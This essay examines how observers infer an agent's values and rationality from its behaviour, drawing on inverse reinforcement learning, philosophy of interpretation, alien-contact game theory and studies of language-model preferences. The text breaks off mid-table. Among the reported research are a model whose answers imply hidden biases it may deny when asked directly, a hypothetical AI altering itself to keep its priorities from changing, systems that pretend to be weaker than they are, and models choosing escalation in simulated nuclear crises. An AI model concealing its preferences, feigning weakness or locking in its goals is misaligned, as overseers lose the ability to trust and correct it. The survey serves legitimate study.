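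Misjudging how often an agent makes random errors is much less harmful. Suppose B shares 80 per cent of the time, and an observer applies the logit formula from the previous section. If the observer assumes that λ is 2, they infer that sharing is worth 0.69 more to B than seizing. If they assume that λ is 5, they infer a difference of 0.28. A wrong λ changes all such differences by the same proportion, so the observer still ranks B's options correctly.

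Small errors in recording behaviour can do more damage. If B shares 50.1 per cent of the time, the logit formula implies that B slightly prefers sharing, but if the observer records 49.9 per cent, it implies the opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that under standard models of noisy choice, an arbitrarily small recording error can completely reverse the inferred preferences. In their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they point out that the proof relies on agents who are almost indifferent between outcomes. Such agents are probably rare, and these mistakes matter little to them. They also cite simulations by Chan and his colleagues as evidence that a wrong model of the agent can cause large errors, but that improving the model reduces them. Observers may therefore do much better in practice than in the worst case, but this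 isn't guaranteed.

### What recent methods still assume

Recent methods replace perfect planning with more realistic assumptions, but they still assume a lot about the planner. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) assumes that a demonstrator plans with limited rationality, then works backwards from a few examples to infer the demonstrator's goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers agents for whom attention takes effort, and infers both their values and how much effort it takes. Under this model, an agent may miss something because it sensibly decided that looking wasn't worth the effort. If B walked past a second well, such a method could explain this by the effort of searching, but it would go wrong if B had seen the well and forgotten it.

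An observer may also be unsure what an agent believes about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour can reveal these beliefs. Several sets of beliefs may fit the same behaviour, so the paper considers which actions those beliefs would allow when circumstances change. For example, A might learn that B could either share or seize in a drought, but not which B would do.

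An observer can also aim to learn less about the agent's values. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that players are approximately optimal and looks for any reward function that leads to roughly the same best responses as the true one. This is enough to predict B in the games it covers, but it can miss what B cares about. Take B's payoffs in the second table for the well, and add 10 to both of its payoffs when A seizes:

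| | B shares | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **If A shares** | 5 | 4 |
| **If A seizes** | 10 | 12 |

B still does better by sharing if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to share. But B now hopes that A will seize, not share as it hoped before. If each side has to choose without seeing the other's choice, A can't tell these two versions of B apart by watching B choose. The difference would matter if A wanted to help B, or to offer it something in return for sharing.

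### Must an interpreter assume rationality?

Some philosophers have argued that observers must assume some rationality in anyone they interpret, because beliefs and desires make no sense without it. Donald Davidson argued for this in the 1970s by considering *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter tries to understand a speaker without already knowing the speaker's language or beliefs. Suppose a companion sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, which is another kind of sailing boat. He may have misidentified the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. His remark depends on both what he believes and what he means by "yawl", just as B's behaviour depends on both its values and its planner.

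Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter should understand speakers in a way that makes most of their beliefs true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He did not think of this as a guess that evidence might refute, because a person can be wrong about the Earth only if many of their other beliefs about it are right. If almost all of those beliefs were false, an interpreter would have no reason to say that they were about the Earth.

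In 1974, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and language. The interpreter must attribute beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does and that would be reasonable for someone with his history. This allows for mistakes that misleading evidence would explain. In 1983, Lewis pointed out that assuming rationality is not enough to identify Karl's beliefs and desires, because strange desires combined with strange beliefs can fit the same behaviour. Karl might want a long life, or he might want one unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thought that interpreters must presume against desires like the second. His presumption is an early example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

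Dennett based his argument on the success of the intentional stance, which he illustrated in 1971 with a chess computer. A person could predict the computer's moves from its physics or its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will find a good move. When a fault makes the computer blunder, the person has to explain the mistake from the program or the circuits. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behavior by taking the intentional stance.

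The intentional stance doesn't help A choose among the four explanations of B's sharing, since they make the same predictions. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, an essay that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's result, argues that Dennett ascribes preferences to predict behaviour, while someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences has to know what they are.

### Similar to us, or right?

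Stephen Stich objected in 1981 that people ascribe beliefs to each other without assuming much rationality. If a boy selling lemonade for 12 cents a glass takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change, most people would say he got the subtraction wrong. They have made similar mistakes themselves, so they don't look for an unusual belief about coins that would make his answer correct.

Stich thought that people ascribe beliefs to someone based on how similar that person is to them. In a 1983 book, he described Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss. She still says that President McKinley was assassinated, but she can't say whether he is dead or what an assassination is. This makes it hard to tell whether she believes that he was assassinated. Stich thought this was because her thinking had become too different from other people's for the usual descriptions to fit.

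Richard Grandy proposed the *principle of humanity* in 1973. Under this principle, an interpreter should assume that another person's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world much as the interpreter's own do. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. He can see a man who isn't a philosopher drinking water from a martini glass. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who simply tried to make Paul's statement true would take him to mean the man in the garden. Under Grandy's principle, Paul means the man he can see and has mistaken the water for a martini, as anyone might.

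In the 1980s, Christopher Cherniak argued that to have beliefs and desires at all, an agent must do some of the things that are appropriate given those beliefs and desires, but need not do all of them. He called this *minimal rationality*. No real agent can be perfectly consistent. Even 138 independent beliefs can be true or false in about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ combinations. Cherniak calculated that a computer could not check them all in 20 billion years, even if it checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton.

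### How much rationality does the argument need?

Davidson and Dennett give good reasons to think that an agent with beliefs and desires cannot be completely irrational. Cherniak's minimal rationality condition is enough to account for this, and it is weaker than the assumption of rough rationality. A minimally rational B might panic at the well, misjudge the odds or contradict itself. The argument also applies only to agents that have beliefs and desires, and it does not show that any particular stranger has them.

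Even a condition as weak as minimal rationality rules out a perfect minimizer, which never does what its desires recommend. It does not rule out a B that values sharing for its own sake, which is perfectly rational, or a B with no desires, which has none to act against. To decide between these and the overcautious B, A needs an assumption about what B is likely to value.

The chess player shows how such assumptions can work together. Suppose a weak player who wants to win takes an undefended queen 70 per cent of the time, while a skilled player who wants to lose takes it 5 per cent of the time. Before watching her play, an observer thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that she is the weak player and a 1 per cent chance that she is the skilled one. If she then leaves five queens alone, the chance that she wants to lose rises to about 76 per cent. But if the observer also thinks that she might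 want to win and reason backwards, and that such a player would leave queens alone just as often as one who wants to lose, the five moves don't help the observer tell those two possibilities apart.

The observer based both the 1 per cent and the 70 per cent on experience of people. Grandy's principle works well among people because their bodies, needs and upbringings have much in common. An interpreter can still expect a non-human agent to resemble people in some ways, since every physical agent has limited time and memory, but can infer little from this about which mistakes the agent makes and even less about what it wants. Very few strong human chess players try to lose every game. But a programmer can make a strong chess program try to lose by reversing the sign of the score it maximizes, so an observer can't infer how rare such programs are from how rare such people are.

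## What changes when the other agent is an alien or an augmented human?

If expedition B came from another planet, A could not use its experience of people to judge what B wants or which mistakes B tends to make. A would have to rely on arguments about what any intelligent creature is likely to be like. If B were instead made up of augmented humans, people whose abilities a drug, an implant or a genetic change has raised, A might rely too much on its experience of people.

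### Would aliens think as people do?

The AI researcher Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expected that people could talk to aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He argued that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so any intelligence needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, to split hard problems into easier ones, and to plan. He also argued that evolving minds try simple ideas first, and that few simple ideas can do any given job.

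Minsky based this second argument partly on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow, in which they examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Most of them stopped, erased their input or got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted. Minsky concluded that a mind that searches through simple processes will find exactly our arithmetic. Nobody can make a working number system that leaves out 4, for example, because 2 + 2 would need a new answer, and then all the other sums would have to change too.

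Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and accepts that they may not apply to aliens who have evolved far beyond a concern with survival. Even if sound, they concern B's cognition, not its values. He suggests that the concept of utility may be nearly as universal as arithmetic, but people have that concept and still make choices that don't maximize their expected utility. Since B had crossed space to reach the well, A could also conclude that B must be able to plan, at least when building ships. B may still be bad at predicting strangers, since it may never have met one.

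The philosopher Nicholas Rescher was more doubtful. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, which appeared in the same 1985 collection as Minsky's essay, he argued that two species living in the same universe need not develop the same science. What inquirers discover depends on their senses, their needs and the questions that interest them, so creatures in a dark ocean might know a lot about currents but nothing about stars.

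Theories of rational play could differ even more than theories of physics, because experiments can't settle what counts as the solution to a game the way they can correct a mistake about gravity. Suppose two players each secretly write down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever writes the lower number receives that amount, and the other gets nothing. If they tie, neither gets anything. The only equilibrium is for both to write 0. But a player who writes 0 always gets nothing, while a player who writes 50 sometimes gets 50. A theorist who looks for equilibria will recommend 0, and one who first rules out any choice that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse will reject it. Since human theorists disagree about cases like this, A can't assume that B's theorists resolved them in any particular way.

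Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that an alien civilization would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goals. This is another instrumental convergence argument, and it too would leave A not knowing whether B would trade for the water or fight for it.

More specific predictions require more specific assumptions about values. In *Where are the aliens?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) describe researcher Anders Sandberg's hypothesis that advanced civilizations are dormant. Computing takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is getting colder, so a civilization that wanted to do as much computing as possible might wait for trillions of years. But if it cared just 1 per cent less about each century than about the one before, waiting that long would be far from worthwhile. A later paper also disputes the physics.

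### What natural selection can produce

Evolution gives A another reason to expect sensible behaviour, because natural selection can bring a population to a Nash equilibrium without anyone reasoning about the game. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains this with a contest between Hawks, which fight over food, and Doves, which don't. The payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
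|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which behave as their parents did. If one animal in ten is a Hawk, Hawks get an average payoff of 1.7 and Doves 0.9, so Hawks become more common. If nine in ten are Hawks, Hawks average −0.7 and Doves 0.1, so Hawks become rarer. The population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, the same equilibrium a game theorist would calculate for players who randomize. Imitation or trial and error can also lead a population to this mix.

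Selection does not always lead to an equilibrium. Side-blotched lizards, for example, have three kinds of male. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. Each kind becomes more common when the kind it beats is common, so their numbers keep cycling.

Even where selection has reached an equilibrium, it favoured whatever left the most offspring in past conditions. Suppose B's ancestors settled at half Hawks and half Doves, and B's people then invented weapons that mean each side loses 100 in a fight instead of 1. The equilibrium share of Hawks would fall to 1 in 101. But if B's people still had their ancestors' instincts, half of them would keep fighting until learning or further selection changed this. Those instincts would also have evolved for dealing with their own kind. No similar process has selected civilizations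 for how they treat strangers from other planets.

### Would rational aliens attack?

Several writers have used game theory to ask whether a rational alien civilization would destroy ours. Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so no evidence yet supports or refutes these analyses.

*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) sets out a simple game based on the "Dark Forest", an idea named after a novel by Cixin Liu. Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal. If it does, a more advanced civilization can reply, stay silent or destroy Earth. If the civilization destroys Earth, it gains because Earth can no longer threaten it, and Earth gets −1. Every other outcome is worth 0 to both. A rational civilization would therefore destroy Earth if it received a signal, so Earth should keep quiet.

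This conclusion follows from payoffs in which attacking has no downside and friendship has no value. If the attacker's dislike of killing or fear of retaliation outweighed its desire for extra safety, it would leave Earth alone.

*Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) applied game theory to a related scenario known as "deadly probes", in which a civilization sends out machines to destroy any other civilizations they find. It matters whose rationality an analyst assumes in this scenario, because fear of retaliation might stop a rational civilization from launching the probes but would not affect a probe that just follows its instructions.

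Korhonen (2013) argues in *MAD with aliens?* that fear of retaliation would deter most attacks. He assumes that civilizations are "somewhat rational actors" that weigh risks and benefits, and that no attack or defence is certain to work. To escape punishment, an attacker has to identify all the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid provoking any other civilization. If it is 95 per cent sure of each step, its chance of escaping is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 18.5 per cent that someone will retaliate. If it is only 90 per cent sure of each, the chance of retaliation rises to 34 per cent.

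The attacker would also be working from old information. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. Light from the victim would take 200 years to arrive and the attack at least another 200, by which time the victim might have settled other worlds. A few survivors could also rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing at 1 per cent a year could reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still short compared with the age of a species.

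However, a civilization deciding whether to attack also has to consider the risk of doing nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its neighbour will one day attack, and that this would do as much damage as retaliation. Striking first then reduces its risk of such damage from 30 to 18.5 per cent. A rational but suspicious civilization might therefore attack despite Korhonen's figures.

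Korhonen's conclusion also depends on what the attacker values. He estimates from discussions of nuclear strategy that threatening 1 to 10 per cent of everything a civilization has would be enough to deter it. An alien species might accept much larger losses. Korhonen also treats attacks motivated by xenophobia as irrational and sets them aside, but a civilization that considers it a sacred duty to destroy others might be rational and have terrible values.

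*Colder Wars* concludes instead that mutual deterrence would fail in space and pre-emptive strikes would be almost certain. In a talk summarized in the Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg also says that mutually assured destruction fails on a large enough scale. But he thinks other things could prevent wars, such as an advantage for defenders or a threat to destroy whatever the attacker wants to capture. So even if A knew that B was rational, A's prediction would depend on what weapons and defences are possible.

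### Fear without a common language

Two civilizations that both want peace may still fight if neither can reassure the other. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) argues that this is likely, because people learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers in a shared setting. Radio messages between stars provide no such setting, and replies take too long. Each side may then attack because it fears the other will, which theorists call a *Hobbesian trap*.

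Their analysis is informal, but numbers help to show how the trap works. Suppose both civilizations have these payoffs:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | −100, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, −100 | −50, −50 |

A and B each do best if both wait. But if A thinks B will strike with probability q, waiting is worth 4 − 104q and striking is worth 3 − 53q, so A should wait only if q is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. B has to make the same calculation about A. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact with aliens is an underestimated threat to humanity's survival, and that revealing an alien civilization's location would be dangerous.

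The trap is easier to avoid if both sides value peace more. If peace were worth 10 to each side instead of 4, perhaps because they could exchange knowledge, A could wait as long as q was below about 12 per cent. Dropping the assumption that B is rational could help or hurt. If B never strikes first, whatever it expects of A, A is safe, but A will still be tempted to strike until it learns this.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilizations, of which the stronger could instantly destroy the weaker. The weaker one was growing and might overtake it. A civilization lost 1 if it was destroyed, and in some versions it also lost 0.1 if it attacked, mainly to represent moral reluctance. The stronger civilization's best choice depended on how it modelled the other:

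| The stronger civilization thinks the other | If attacking is free | If attacking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | Attacks if it might be overtaken | Attacks more often the surer it is of being overtaken |
| Is rational, with the same attack cost as its own | Always attacks | Never attacks |
| Is rational, but equally likely to find attacking free or costly | Not tested | Attacks up to 23 per cent of the time |

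A rational neighbour that is reluctant to attack has no reason to do so after overtaking the stronger civilization, which can no longer threaten it. A neighbour that acts at random might attack anyway, and so might one that doesn't mind attacking. Assuming that the neighbour was rational therefore prevented attacks only when the stronger civilization also knew that it was reluctant to attack. The 23 per cent figure has a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points, so the simulation gives only a rough idea of how often doubts about values lead to war. It also leaves out the delays and surviving victims that Korhonen's argument depends on.

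Jebari and Andrea Asker later proposed a way out of the trap in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). They argue that people who found one civilization nearby should expect many more that they hadn't seen, in which case something may be preventing civilizations from attacking each other. If both sides reason this way, each will think the other is unlikely to attack, and neither will have to attack out of fear. This works only if B draws the same conclusion from the same evidence, so it assumes more about B's thinking than a desire to survive.

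### Does greater ability make people more rational?

A would not have these translation problems with an augmented human, and might expect someone more intelligent to be easier to treat as rational. No existing drug or implant makes healthy people far more intelligent, so the best evidence comes from ordinary differences in intelligence between people.

Some of the evidence supports that expectation. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave 780 students a test of abstract reasoning and then had them play a number-guessing game in groups of three. The target was 70 per cent of the group's average, so the equilibrium was again 0. Each group played ten rounds and saw the results after each one. Students with higher test scores chose numbers closer to equilibrium and earned more. They also took more steps of reasoning when they knew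 their opponents had scored well, while students with lower scores did not.

Intelligence helps much less with some other errors. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West report that 121 of 150 students wrongly thought Linda, the outspoken philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The other 29 had scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT, a US college admissions test.

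Those students could compare the two statements about Linda and notice the contradiction. People can't do this when each of them sees only one version of a problem. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West used mostly designs of this kind. In seven studies, they found that many well-known biases, including the one in the Linda problem, did not correlate with cognitive ability.

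They and their colleague Maggie Toplak describe another example in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013). Some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same thing about an American car in Germany, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent students were about as biased as the rest. However, university students vary less in ability than the whole population, which can make a correlation harder to detect.

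These results suggest that enhancement could make B much better at calculating but no less inclined to favour its own side. But the results come from ordinary people, and enhancement might work differently. A drug could improve one faculty without improving others that usually go with it. It could also change what a person wants, as some Parkinson's drugs do when they cause compulsive gambling in some patients.

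A would probably notice that its usual assumptions might not fit an alien. But an augmented B looks and talks like other people, so A may keep using a model based on them without realizing that it no longer works. In the earlier example, B threatens to fight unless A leaves the well, and A should refuse if the chance that B will fight is below 1 in 102. Suppose ordinary people carry out such threats 1 time in 500, but B has had a treatment that dulls fear, and people like B carry them out 1 time in 50. A would refuse, expecting this to be worth 3.6 on average, when it was worth slightly less than 0. Giving in would have been worth 2, provided that B then left A in peace.

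A can at least question B in a language they share, and can find out which treatments B has had. But A would have to check separately for each change that matters to its decision. A test showing that B has an excellent memory would give A almost no evidence about whether B is afraid to fight.

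## What changes when the other agent is an AI system?

If an AI system runs expedition B, A might expect game theory to describe B better than it describes people, since a computer doesn't get tired or panic. Tang and Xu (2025) write in *AI Plays?* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory seems to suit "super-rational AI agents" better than it suits human groups, but they do not test this. Other writers have argued that inconsistent agents lose things they value, so either training or the agents themselves will remove the inconsistencies.

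### Do inconsistent agents lose out?

Suppose B prefers a tent to a map, a map to a compass, and a compass to a tent, and will give up a barrel of water for any swap it likes. B starts with a tent. A trader gives it the compass for the tent and a barrel, then the map for the compass and a barrel, then the tent for the map and a barrel. B ends up with its original tent and three fewer barrels. Economists call this a *money pump*. It doesn't work on an agent that maximizes expected utility, because such an agent assigns each item a single utility, so its preferences can't form a cycle.

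Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximizer risks ending up with less than it could have had. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. The theorems that people usually cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility, but not that an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything. That claim needs a separate argument, and Thornley thinks the argument fails for the axiom that an agent can compare any two options.

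Suppose B prefers a good map to a torn one but can't rank either map against a compass. B might swap the good map for the compass, and later the compass for the torn map, leaving it worse off than when it started. B can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up. It would then refuse the torn map without having to decide how maps compare with compasses.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent may still have a reason to change. Suppose B cares about water and safety and accepts an offer only if it leaves B with no less of either. B is equally likely to be offered 3 units of water for 1 unit of safety or 3 units of safety for 1 unit of water. It will refuse either offer. If it had committed in advance to accept whichever came, it would have gained 1 unit of each on average. But B can benefit this way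 only if it foresees the offers and can bind itself.

Whether B is worse off also depends on its values. If B keeps swapping tents and maps, it may enjoy trading and consider an afternoon of it worth three barrels.

### Would training or self-modification remove the flaws?

Some AI researchers expect AI systems to become more rational as they become more capable, however they start out, an idea they call *convergent rationality*. One reason is that developers train systems to score well, and errors lower the score. A system that can change itself might also correct its own errors. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would want to remove inconsistencies that waste its resources.

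Training tends to correct a flaw only if the flaw lowers the training score. Suppose a flaw appears in one task out of 10,000 and lowers the score on that task by 1 per cent. It lowers the average score by one part in a million, so training will hardly correct it. But if A's encounter with B is an unusual situation that brings out the flaw, the flaw could still determine what happens to the well.

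Self-modification could make B more consistent without making its aims less strange. Suppose B always cares only about the next five days. On Monday it makes a plan that runs to Friday, but by Wednesday it also cares about the weekend and abandons the plan. On Monday, B therefore has a reason to prevent its priorities from changing. If it succeeds, it will carry out its plan and not care what happens after Friday.

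B could also be dangerous without being rational in every respect. It might be much better than people at planning an attack but worse at judging whether the attack was in its interest.

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that even two almost perfectly rational systems might not reach an equilibrium. One example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In the model, each system commits to a sequence of moves that it repeats forever, and a system with more computing power has to use a longer sequence. If both sequences are four moves long, at least one system can always gain by switching to a sequence that wins every round. If one sequence has four moves and the other has five, each move in one meets every move in the other equally often, so neither system can time its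 moves to beat the other's, and only the proportion of heads in each sequence matters.

Li and Deng prove that two systems with growing and nearly equal power can approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player game if their power always differs slightly, but may fail to if their power is exactly equal. If they can also pretend to be weaker than they are, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in this model. The systems can't adapt to each other once play begins, so the results may not apply to systems that can. Still, they suggest that two copies of one powerful system may not play each other as textbook rational players would.

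### How consistent are the preferences of language models?

Most of the measurements come from large language models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 of them, including GPT-4o, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

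Larger models were also closer to expected-utility maximizers in other ways. A single utility function fitted their answers better, and the value they put on a gamble was closer to the average value of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had rated highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

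These results are the best evidence here for convergent rationality, but they depend on how the researchers asked the questions. Mazeika and colleagues required the models to answer "A" or "B", presented each pair of outcomes in both orders, and combined the answers. If a model always picks the first outcome, this method records it as indifferent, even though its answers in either order alone look like firm preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that the preferences of leading models were highly unstable when the question format changed.

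Some of Mazeika and colleagues' findings also count against the standard picture of a rational agent. GPT-4o's answers about money discounted the future *hyperbolically*, as people's often do, and this pattern fitted larger models better than smaller ones. A hyperbolic discounter might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. GPT-4o's answers also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly.

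Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models questions that psychologists had used to expose human errors. In one pair of questions, people first imagine they have received $1,000 and choose between gaining $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. Then they imagine they have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer the same final amounts, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

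On six questions like these about preferences, larger and newer models made more of the errors that people make. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, the later Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. But on ten questions about beliefs, larger and newer models were more accurate. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them work out what is true.

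This is compatible with the low rate of circular preferences, because a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still treat the same gamble differently when someone describes it as a loss. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to act as rational investors who maximize expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational.

### Do more capable systems make more systematic errors?

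If B makes mistakes, A would like to know whether B tends to make the same one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) studied this by giving models the same tasks many times. It divides each model's error into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers differ from each other. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance the model's *error-incoherence*.

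For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same squared error, but all from variance. A model can also become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. If its squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and its variance from 9 to 4, its error falls from 18 to 5, but the share from variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

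Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But even on a single question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

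As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

They add that their tasks had clear right answers and that they saw no meaningful mismatch between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They worry that where there is such a mismatch, bias would come to dominate as models improve. An agent can also be biased without having a wrong goal, for example if it makes the same arithmetic mistake every time.

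Averaging several answers to a question reduces inconsistent errors like these, because averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth. But A meets B only once, so if B seizes the well by mistake, A can't average that with nine occasions on which B would have shared it.

### Guessing what others will guess

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of the number-guessing game that researchers had already run with people. Each model answered 50 times per version. In one version, 18 players tried to guess two thirds of the average, and the researchers told the models that the other players were undergraduates with the same abilities as themselves. They later repeated the game in different words. The students in the original experiment had averaged 36.7. The models' averages were:

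| Model | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 6.6 |

All five models guessed closer to the equilibrium of 0 than the students did, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than people do. But the best guess against those students was about 25. With the original wording, the two GPT models guessed close to that, while Llama, which guessed nearest to the equilibrium, would usually have lost.

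With only two players, a guess of 0 can never lose, because the lower of two different guesses is always closer to two thirds of their average. A player can see this without predicting anything about the opponent, so the opponent's skill should make no difference. Yet the five models averaged between 18.7 and 26.0 against economics students, and all guessed lower when told that the opponent came from the audience of a conference on decision-making.

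Other experiments with this game give different results. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports that models playing each other took between zero and one step of reasoning, fewer than people had taken in earlier experiments. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that most earlier research had models play other models, and instead tests models against records of human play.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player version of the guessing game against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. As the title indicates, people expected these opponents to be rational. They were wrong, but the mistake need not have made them lose, because any guess below 50 would have won, including the equilibrium guess of 0.

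### How do AI systems model people?

B's choice may depend on how rational it thinks A is. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the gamble that had the higher average payout. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that gamble and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

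A person may reasonably prefer a certain $45 to a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble pays more on average. So GPT-4o may have underestimated people's dislike of risk as well as their tendency to make mistakes. Its predictions matched people's choices better when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, the correlation between its answers and the option with the higher average payout fell to 0.28. When GPT-4-Turbo answered immediately, it seemed to ignore the probabilities entirely in some cases. The same model can therefore treat people as calculating carefully or hardly at all, depending on the prompt.

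Liu and colleagues also had models infer what people wanted from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's own, because people also tend to interpret each other's choices as rational. An AI system may therefore seem to understand people very well while predicting their choices badly.

This could cause trouble at the well if A has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs but plans to share out of habit. If B has the friendlier payoffs and assumes that A is rational, B will seize, even though it would rather have shared. A might avoid this by making its habit known to B.

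### Why one scale of rationality is not enough

Tang and Xu give each player a "degree of rationality" between 0 and 1, which is the weight of its true values in its payoff. The remaining weight goes to a "distortion" such as anger or guilt. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two friends feel guilty about betraying each other. Both cooperate if their degree of rationality is below one half and defect if it is above.

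No single number of this kind could describe the models in these experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered every question about beliefs correctly, yet Bini and colleagues found its preferences less rational than ChatGPT's. Rewording the same game raised GPT-4o mini's average guess from 22 to 34. The number would have to vary with the task and the wording, and A would need to know both to learn anything about B from it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures models in six separate areas, from psychology to game theory, and finds them more inclined to cooperate than people are.

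This is easy to forget, because a person who is very good at one thing is often good at related things. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research in which people predicted how well a GPT-4-generation model would do on one question from how it had done on another. Their predictions were often wrong, because the models' strengths did not follow human patterns. If B calculates its water supply perfectly, A should not take this as evidence that B will judge A's intentions well.

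### Play in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a setting closer to the one Schelling wrote about. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 simulated crises. Each model met each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some crises had a deadline. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

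| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
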